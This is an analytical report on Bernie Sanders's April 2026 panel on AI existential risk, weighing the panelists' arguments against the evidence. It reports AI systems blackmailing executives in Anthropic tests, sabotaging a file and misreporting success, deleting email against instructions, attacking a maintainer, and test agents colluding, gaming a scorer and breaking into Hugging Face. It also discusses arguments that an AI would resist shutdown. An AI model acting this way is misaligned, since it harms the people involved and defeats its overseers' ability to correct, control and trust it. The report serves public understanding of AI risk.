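# Bernie Sanders's April 2026 panel of US and Chinese scientists on the existential threat of AI

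## The panel, its speakers and the politics around it

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020, chaired a public discussion at the US Capitol on the evening of Wednesday 29 April 2026. The panel discussed whether people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence, and what governments should do about it together. Two researchers joined him in person and two by video from China. The event page from Sanders's office gives its official title as *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. The discussion lasted roughly 75 minutes and was livestreamed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Most of the people in the room were congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible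 Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

Sanders alone convened the panel. It was not a committee hearing, and the speakers did not testify under oath or take questions from other members of Congress.

Chinese accounts date the event to Thursday 30 April because it was already 7 a.m. in Beijing when Sanders opened the discussion at 7 p.m. in Washington. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, uses the Chinese date. It also rewords the event's title to "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation", leaving out the words "threat" and "need".

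Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the founder and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, has worked for years on how to make AI systems pursue the right goals. The speakers from China, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, both sit on the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, a state advisory body. Xue, who chairs the committee, is a scholar of science and technology policy at Tsinghua University, and Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The press described the panelists as "American and Chinese scientists", though Krueger works in Canada and Xue studies policy.

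The panel's argument depended on a few terms. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task; nobody knew of such a system when the panel met. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Krueger told the audience that this worry is about AI agents, which take actions over many steps with little human direction, unlike chatbots, which only answer questions. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

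The speakers define superintelligence slightly differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a Future of Life Institute press release, defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, which leaves open whether people could control it. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, issued by his office twelve days after the panel, Sanders described a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". His definition assumes that people could not control a superintelligence, which was the question the panel was debating.

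### How Sanders came to the subject

Sanders's interest in AI began mainly with its effect on jobs. In October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and his office repeated the figure when it advertised his next event on the subject. In a 2025 interview with the technology site Gizmodo, mostly about unemployment and inequality, he also raised the risk of losing control of AI. He said he had just spoken by phone with a leading AI expert, whom he would not name, and that very knowledgeable people feared humans would be unable to control the technology. He called this "kind of the doomsday scenario" but did not discuss it further.

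On 18 November 2025, Sanders appeared at Georgetown University with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI and who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy (2025), Sanders ended the evening by asking the students who saw AI as a positive force in their own lives, and many raised their hands. He then asked who was worried about its impact, and almost all did. An op-ed he wrote before the panel, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, on his office's website, also raises the existential question, after questions about the environment and robot soldiers.

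On 20 February 2026, after private meetings with technology executives, Sanders spoke at Stanford University in California alongside Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley. The event was titled "Who Controls the Future of AI: Oligarchs or the People?", according to a photo caption in The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Gambino reported in *'Slow this thing down'* that Sanders said Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the speed and scale of what was coming. He also repeated his call for a moratorium on new AI data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run their systems. Khanna shared his alarm but opposed a moratorium, and wanted instead to "steer" the build-out with rules on renewable energy and water.

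Sanders turned the call into legislation a month later. On 25 March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York presented the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt construction of new AI data centers in the United States until strong national safeguards are in place. In April he made the case for it in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. In it he asks six times how the country can "rush forward". The first five questions concern jobs, companionship, privacy, democracy, and the strain on power and water, and the sixth concerns extinction. He blamed Congress's inaction on an industry that, by his count, had spent more than $185 million on politics.

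The op-ed does not mention China or a treaty, and its last line is that the American people must decide the future of AI. It does not address an obvious objection. A US moratorium would slow American companies, and anyone who thinks the United States is in a contest with China will ask what China would do in the meantime. Krueger told the panel that he hears this objection more than almost any other. The April panel was Sanders's first substantial attempt to answer it, and it moved extinction from the end of his list to the top.

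### The opening speech

Sanders began with a prediction by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger than the industrial one and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two to get a hundred times the impact, a rhetorical figure more than a real calculation. His next figure is more defensible. He said four companies would spend almost $700 billion on data centers in 2026, equivalent to the cost of the whole Manhattan Project every three weeks.

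At $700 billion a year, three weeks come to about $40 billion. We Are The Mighty's *This WWII aviation program was more expensive than the Manhattan Project* puts the Manhattan Project's cost at about $2 billion at the time, or some $36 billion in 2026 money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives $22 billion in 2008 dollars, which is about $33 billion now that prices have risen by roughly half. The comparison therefore holds if the $700 billion figure is correct.

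That number was a forecast, and forecasts were rising. In February the same four companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) had expected to spend about $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The day after the panel, Goldman wrote in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) that the total could pass $700 billion, up from about $410 billion the year before. The total covers all capital spending, though data centers are the main driver. Goldman put spending in the latest quarter at a little over $130 billion, or about $10 billion a week. At that pace, the companies would match the cost of the Manhattan Project in three and a half weeks, so Sanders had rounded slightly in his own favour.

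Sanders briefly covered lost jobs, lonely teenagers, surveillance and faked election material before turning to the existential threat. The richest people in the world, he said, were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He left the technical argument to his guests and instead cited Hinton, with his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent; Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field; Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and even David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who had called human-level AI "a potential successor species" in a post he later deleted.

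Sanders relied mainly on two documents from 2023. The first was an open letter that Tegmark had organised through the Future of Life Institute. More than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed it early on, and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives a later count of over 33,700. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No such pause followed. The second document, which Krueger initiated, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, and this time so did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It doesn't ask anyone to stop doing anything, which probably made it easier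 for them to sign. That also makes it weaker support than Sanders wanted, because it shows agreement that the danger deserves attention but not agreement on a remedy.

Sanders then said there had been no pause and no treaty of the kind governments made on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In the Senate, he said, there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat". The subject had at least been raised there, since minutes earlier he had quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, warning about it "right here in the U.S. Senate" a few days before.

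### Washington in April 2026

The usual view in Washington was that the United States and China were racing for a decisive lead in AI, and that slowing down meant losing. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes this view as dominant in both parties and gives the usual reason for it, that the winner will be either a democracy or an authoritarian state. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, endorsed the race. Its top recommendation, quoted in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. Sanders also invoked the Manhattan Project, but as a warning.

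The formal hearing on AI and China was in the House, where a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party scheduled it for 16 April. The notice, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee to Hold Hearing on China’s Campaign* (2026), lists three witnesses, all from American research and policy organisations, and gives the subject as how China was stealing America's lead. In that climate, two Chinese speakers on a senator's panel were bound to be controversial, and Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* appeared before the event began.

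Some of the dissent from this consensus came from the right. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, had called AI one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had introduced legislation to restrict its use in fields such as medicine and banking. Tegmark told the panel that he and his wife joke about a "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition". But agreement that AI is dangerous did not extend to talking to Beijing. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine sympathetic to diplomacy with China, called Sanders the only prominent politician then asking for serious international cooperation on the risk. Cooperation had more support outside elected office. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three American policy researchers, describe in *Ahead of Beijing* a trip to China at almost the same time, during which they raised the risk of losing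 control of AI with Chinese counterparts.

Sanders defended the panel by pointing to President Trump's plan to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. If Trump could sit down with Xi, he told reporters on the afternoon of the panel, scientists from the two countries could sit down with each other, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). During the discussion he said he was "surprised and delighted" to read that AI safety would be on the summit's agenda. That was premature, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported a week later that the two governments were still considering it.

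### The record of the evening, and the 95 per cent

The best record of what the speakers said is the full transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, published by Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. It can be checked against the video on Sanders's YouTube account, to which Krueger pointed readers in his post *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*. The newsletter's introduction mistakenly says "Last Friday (April 30)", which was a Thursday, but the transcript shows several errors in other coverage. Broadband Breakfast reported that Xue had briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI, but in the transcript Zeng says that he did. It also reported that all four panelists agreed that Hinton's warning is not overstated, but only three did. Sanders instead asked Xue whether countries had worked together effectively, and Xue never gave a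 view on Hinton's odds. Tsinghua's institute reported that Sanders closed with a call to balance innovation and safety, but he made no such call. He ended by talking about the survival of the human race and bringing countries together.

Broadband Breakfast also attributes to Sanders a claim that Tegmark made, that 95 per cent of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Tegmark had been using a version of the line since 22 October 2025, when Nolan (2025) quoted him in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The number comes from a survey that his institute released that month. The full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 adults interviewed between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

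Tegmark's 95 per cent against a race is everyone in the survey who did not choose the fastest option. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 5 per cent of respondents thought such AI should be developed "as quickly as possible". On superhuman AI, 64 per cent said that companies should never develop it or should do so only once it is shown to be safe and controllable. Another 16 per cent gave answers that the pollsters classed as ambiguous, and a further 16 per cent were content with development. Most of this last group chose normal business processes over maximum speed, so Tegmark's 95 per cent includes about one American in ten who would let the companies carry on as usual. The 64 per cent who clearly want a stop or a strict condition are still a large majority, and a later poll with different wording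 found much the same. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and a scientific consensus that it is safe, while 24 per cent were not sure.

Tegmark also cited the 95 per cent figure as a sign of how opinion had moved in "the last five months". The interviews were almost seven months old by then, and a single survey cannot show a change. The Quinnipiac University poll that Sanders had cited in his op-ed would have supported his claim better. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent a year earlier, though that question was about AI in general, not superintelligence.

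## Tegmark and Krueger's case that AI could escape human control

Sanders left it to Tegmark and Krueger to argue that the danger is real, which a large majority in a poll does not prove. They made their case in pieces over the evening, often while answering other questions. Put in order, it has five steps. First, companies are building AI agents to work for long periods without supervision. Second, nobody knows how to give such an agent exactly the goals its makers intend. Third, a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to keep people from switching it off. Fourth, its makers could not find the wrong goal by looking inside it. Fifth, when a more capable species appears, the less capable one usually loses out.

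The claim about what companies are building is the easiest to accept, because the companies describe their aim much as Krueger does. According to Pekingnology's transcript, he said they aim to build systems that can do "everything that people can do". He called alignment an open research problem. He did not say that a system would certainly have the wrong goal, but he argued that developers cannot reliably rule it out, and that getting "very close" to the right goal might still not be enough. Most of the evidence that he and Tegmark offered is about what a system with the wrong goal would do.

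### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Tegmark traced this part of the argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 and later posted a transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

Suppose an agent estimates that it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running and a 20 per cent chance if someone switches it off early. If it chooses actions only by their chance of success, it will prefer any way of staying on that lowers that chance by less than 70 percentage points to being switched off, even if it has no fear of death. Staying on helps with almost any task, and so do money, computing power and information. Omohundro therefore expected very different systems to develop the same tendencies to improve themselves,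 protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Tegmark left out that condition when he told the panel that an AI with "any goal" will want to avoid early shutdown if it is smart enough. The condition matters because much of the disagreement about AI risk is over whether developers can counteract these drives. "Any goal" is also too broad. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the counterexample of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, though such a system would probably have little commercial use.

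A more serious objection is that the argument describes an agent with a single goal and no competing considerations. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), an academic blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects to the idea of machines for which the end always justifies the means. Another AI researcher, Mark Waser, argued in 2008 that highly intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, then from further training in how to behave, and they pick up many competing habits, including obedience. Only experiments can settle how closely such a system resembles Omohundro's agent.

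### The blackmail experiment

Tegmark said one experiment had done so. In his telling, a very smart AI learned that its company would shut it down at 5 p.m. It went into the email system, found that the chief executive responsible was having an affair with a subordinate, and threatened to tell the executive's wife and colleagues. "No one told the AI to do blackmail," he said.

The story is true in outline. It comes from tests that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran in 2025 with an invented company and emails. According to Anthropic's description of the first test, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude attempted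 blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios, this time with a company executive as the victim. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Nolan wrongly calls DeepSeek-R1's rate the lowest. VentureBeat gives a range of 65 to 96 per cent for leading models, and iAfrica reports far lower rates for some models in adapted versions of the test, with 12 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 1 per cent for its o4-mini. Anthropic left o3 and o4-mini out of its main results because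 they misread the original scenario.

The low scores don't fit Tegmark's reading well. OpenAI's o3 was one of the most capable models of its time, yet it blackmailed far less often than the company's GPT-4.1. The tests were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but capability alone does not explain the results. Training probably explains a good part of them.

Tegmark also left out how tightly Anthropic had constrained the test. Anthropic had given the model the emails, so it did not have to break into anything, and its only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. The researchers wrote that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces offer other options. In a harsher version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most models did so when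 they faced both replacement and a conflict with the executive over goals.

A year later the company published a fuller explanation, *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, most of which consisted of ordinary chats with no examples of an agent using tools. In an unfamiliar role, the model seems to have fallen back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in science fiction often do. It also behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude.

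This differs from Anthropic's 2025 account, in which its researchers wrote that the models "calculated it as the optimal path". The earlier account fits Omohundro's argument closely, but the later one fits it badly because a model that copies fictional machines has not worked out that survival serves its goal. The difference would matter little to someone receiving the email. The Next Web (2026) made much the same point, writing that an AI that only plays the part of an evil AI is not far from being one.

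If a gap in training was the cause, better training should fix it, and it largely has. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations, which lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A set of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size. According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Tegmark did not mention this improvement when he told the blackmail story six months after that release.

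A score of zero can be misleading, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero partly because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios built like the test. In situations unlike the test, it still misbehaved far more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. The case is good evidence for Krueger's claim about goals, because Anthropic had taught the model to pass one test and needed other tests to find out that it had learned little else.

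Researchers are still finding new problems in other tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put newer models in charge of invented projects. In one scenario, an AI company planned to remove part of a model's ability to report on its own inner states, and the agent running the work had already objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one of these, it swapped the approved file for a file of zeros, reported that the job had succeeded, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, made one hidden change in 20 runs. The ten other models made no hidden changes in 200 runs, although most sometimes intervened openly without permission.

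Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted this scenario while trying it on Gemini and one Claude model, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test. The same research also found excessive obedience. While helping a fictional founder wind up his company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed his request to delete the record of a suspicious $35,000 payment to him. An agent that never resisted its user would still be dangerous if the user made requests like this.

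### The deleted inbox

Krueger gave a real example. He said a researcher at Meta asked an AI to clean up an inbox, and it began deleting all the emails and ignored repeated orders to stop. The researcher was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, who described the incident herself on 23 February 2026.

Yue's version differs in a few details. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she was using OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act on a person's computer with broad permissions. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted hundreds of emails but not all of them, though the claim that it deleted everything spread widely. Fortune (2026) quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, telling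 the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted "her entire inbox". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" and shut down the processes there.

The agent went ahead because it had lost Yue's instruction to wait. An AI model can hold only so much text in its working memory, and when that fills up, the software compresses the older material. Yue had tried the routine for weeks on a small practice inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger the compression, which dropped the instruction. Tom's Hardware reports that critics considered this almost inevitable, because she had given the instruction in the ordinary chat. Afterwards the agent apologised and recorded her instruction as a permanent rule.

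So the story supports Krueger's immediate point that agents can exceed the authority people give them, but not the idea that a wrong goal leads to resistance. The agent had no competing goal and no plan to keep itself running, and it stopped when Yue killed the program. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, treats the incident as a malfunction.

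Whether the incident counts as a small loss of control depends on the definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that draws on safety engineering, gives two official ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Yue arguably lost that ability for a few minutes. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that many governments support, uses a much stricter definition, under which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The incident doesn't meet that definition, because Yue could regain control by running to another room.

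Krueger could have cited a nastier incident, also involving OpenClaw, in which an agent did push back against a person who stood in its way. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

### What researchers can see inside a model

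Krueger told the panel that developers cannot look inside a model and determine its goals. If they could, these concerns would matter much less. He had asked specialists at a recent workshop who thought the problem was solved, and nobody raised a hand. Tegmark said his group at MIT had worked for years on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts, but he had decided to give it up. He said people wrote the rules of the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but they "grow" today's systems from data and computing power. He thought the world was much closer to building something it could lose control of than to "understanding any of it".

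The word "any" is too strong, because researchers already had partial methods when he spoke, and Anthropic was using one soon afterwards. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company had begun studying how behaviour such as blackmail arises with a technique it calls natural language autoencoders, which converts a model's internal activity into readable text. Kutasov and colleagues diagnosed the blackmail problem differently, by training many variants of a model on different material and comparing the results. This kind of comparison can identify a cause before anyone can observe the mechanism inside the model.

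Investigators can also use a simpler source of information, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It has been useful, but Lynch and colleagues treat it with caution because what a model writes may not match what drives its behaviour. They add that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Krueger's claim was narrower than Tegmark's. He said that nobody understands these systems well enough "to guarantee" that they could detect when one was thinking about turning against people. The work by Anthropic and by Lynch and colleagues does not provide that guarantee. It shows that researchers can often explain a failure after they have seen it. That is useful when failures are small and people have time to learn from them, but Krueger and Tegmark fear a failure too large to learn from.

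### Zoos and lost habitats

Tegmark explained what would follow by telling the audience to visit the Washington zoo and see who is in the cages. He said that when he took his three-year-old son there, the smartest species, humans, was in charge. Krueger preferred to talk about the species that people have driven extinct, usually without meaning to, because they wanted the animals' land for some project.

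Krueger's version is better because it doesn't require a hostile machine, which many people find hard to take seriously. A powerful species can destroy a weaker one through indifference, so the weaker one's fate depends on whether the stronger one cares. If superintelligent systems had large projects of their own and little concern for people, it is hard to see why people would do well.

The argument depends mostly on that "if", though. Evolution shaped human appetites, whereas developers choose how to train an AI and what access to give it. They can also test it and control its power supply, and no other species had comparable control over humans. The analogy treats "AI" as a single species with common interests, when it might be many systems working for rival owners. Human dominance is also incomplete. People have wiped out the dodo but not the rat, despite trying hard. Nor did that dominance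 come from intelligence alone, since people had numbers, tools and thousands of years to accumulate knowledge.

So the analogy shows why harmful goals in AI systems would be so serious, but not that the systems will have them. Krueger more or less acknowledged this when he said that extinction was the most likely outcome of superintelligence built with present technology, "because we understand so little". He believed the other steps of the argument had already shown that harmful goals were likely. Zeng used the same comparison with animals but drew a more hopeful conclusion.

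Tegmark also described how people could lose control without any AI resisting shutdown. Companies and countries could hand more and more decisions to machines for fear of falling behind those that do. People would gradually give away all their influence, and he said that groups nobody needs tend not to fare well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that people could lose control this way, by deliberately releasing highly independent systems. Better alignment would not be enough to prevent this, because it could happen even if every machine did what its owner asked.

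### Krueger's five years

When Sanders asked what AI would look like in ten or twenty years, Krueger said the better question was about the next one or two. He said the leading companies already used AI to write almost all of their code and were trying to automate the research that produces better AI, aiming for superintelligence within a couple of years. He guessed it would take a little longer, "like five, let's say", and said he would be surprised if it took twenty.

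The forecast depends on a feedback loop. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of systems helps to build the next, and progress speeds up. Automated coding is evidence for this, but coding is only one part of research. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast, because people or AI systems still have to choose the experiments and wait for computers to run them. For the feedback loop to work, AI would also have to take over most of the other half.

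His other argument was that sceptics have a poor record. He said that throughout his dozen years in the field, people had named things AI would never do. About half the time a system did the thing within a year, and the other half it already could. That is his impression rather than a count, but he is right that progress has repeatedly beaten expectations. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that superintelligence is impossible or a century away, but it doesn't show that it will arrive in five years rather than ten. The argument about control would still hold if it took longer, although researchers would have more time to solve the problem he works on.

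### The experts' assessment in February 2026

The most authoritative evidence against an immediate danger is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published less than three months before Sanders's panel. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in summarising the science, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel. The report is unlikely to be biased towards complacency, because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the scientists whose alarm Sanders quoted in his opening speech.

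According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the experts judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Such systems would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, though the experts did not say that this was far off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that the relevant abilities had improved in tests over the previous year, including the ability to tell a test from real use. It concludes that there was still too little evidence to say whether and how the behaviour of present systems would lead to a loss of control.

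This is consistent with Krueger's worry but does not justify his confidence. He told the panel that things would "probably" go terribly wrong without a change of course, and he put the chance of catastrophe above 50 per cent. The experts thought the evidence could not yet support any firm forecast, including a forecast that nothing will happen. The Singapore Consensus, published in August 2026, repeats that current abilities are insufficient for a loss of control, but it cites the February assessment for this rather than making a new judgement, although there was new evidence by August.

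### The Hugging Face break-in

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system has to break into software and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but within five days about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the weakness they had to exploit did not allow a break-in.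 While looking for a way to cheat, they noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages. One of them turned the store into a message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used.

Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce one for any task. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and they could have cheated successfully on the first night.

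That effort led to the attack. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. The agents were looking for records of other test runs that might show how the scorer worked. The next day they got in by uploading a malicious dataset, and within hours were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some time, more than 90 per cent joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

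This is much stronger evidence than the blackmail test, because researchers had not scripted a scenario with two outcomes and the victim was a real company. It supports Krueger's warning about goals, since OpenAI wanted agents that could solve security problems and got agents that would do almost anything for a passing score. The agents also showed, to some degree, four of the five abilities that Axios listed: they pursued one goal for days, tampered with records of their actions, got around their isolation and gained access to outside systems.

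The agents did not show the fifth drive, self-preservation, in the events that Wijk and colleagues examined. Wijk and colleagues report no agents fighting to stay on, and some did nearly the opposite. Agents acting as recruiters persuaded others, often ones with little of their budget left, to risk or end their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer behaved. Omohundro's argument does not predict such sacrifice from an agent that cares only about its own task, although the theft of credentials and computing resources fits the drive to acquire resources fairly well.

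The deception was limited too. About 7 per cent of the records contained false output that agents had planted, all of it in small trials that were easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people; their target was the scorer. The attack ended after a large share of the agents stopped together early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. This was not a loss of control by the stricter definition, because there was a path to regaining it, but it comes much closer to meeting the European definition than the inbox case does.

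OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out some of the most important questions. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. They spent six days at the company, which could remove non-public information from their findings. They had to use AI models, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing. This raises doubts about whether people can oversee such systems by reading what they write.

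The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had described cases similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat. It also reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. After the summer of 2026, the early steps of Tegmark and Krueger's argument were no longer speculation, but the final step, in which people permanently lose control, was still a forecast.

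### The sandwich shop

Tegmark wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before they sell a product, as makers of drugs and cars do. He said that if a health inspector finds 17 rats in a kitchen in Washington, the owner cannot sell sandwiches. But if the owner announced that he would instead sell AI girlfriends for ten-year-olds, an AI that can teach terrorists to make biological weapons, and a superintelligence that he does not know how to control, the inspector would have to say that this was legal. With safety standards, companies would put their talent into products that are easy to approve, such as an AI that helps to cure cancer.

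He exaggerated the lack of law, but he was right about the main gap. Federal law already made it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction knowing that they planned to use it. Since January 2026, California had required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Another California law, in force from the same month, required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and added protections for children. American companies that sell in Europe also had to follow the European Union's AI Act. But neither federal law nor the California laws required a company to show that a powerful model was safe before releasing it, whereas a sandwich shop needs a permit before it opens.

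Tegmark was most moved by the case of Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. In Tegmark's paraphrase, the boy asked what the chatbot would say if he could come home to it right now, and it answered, "come to me now, my sweet king". When Sanders asked how he would answer companies that oppose laws to protect children because the United States might lose the AI race, Tegmark told him to have them speak to Garcia.

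Garcia sued in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. Garcia could use the law against the company only after a child had died, which is a fair argument for rules that apply earlier. But the case has little to do with losing control of AI, because Setzer's chatbot was not an agent and did not resist being switched off.

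Standards that AI products must meet before sale would also miss some of what Tegmark feared most. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one at OpenAI, and it did its damage during testing, so an inspection at the time of sale would have come too late. To cover such cases, the rules would have to apply while companies are still building and testing their systems, which is a much larger intervention than inspecting finished products.

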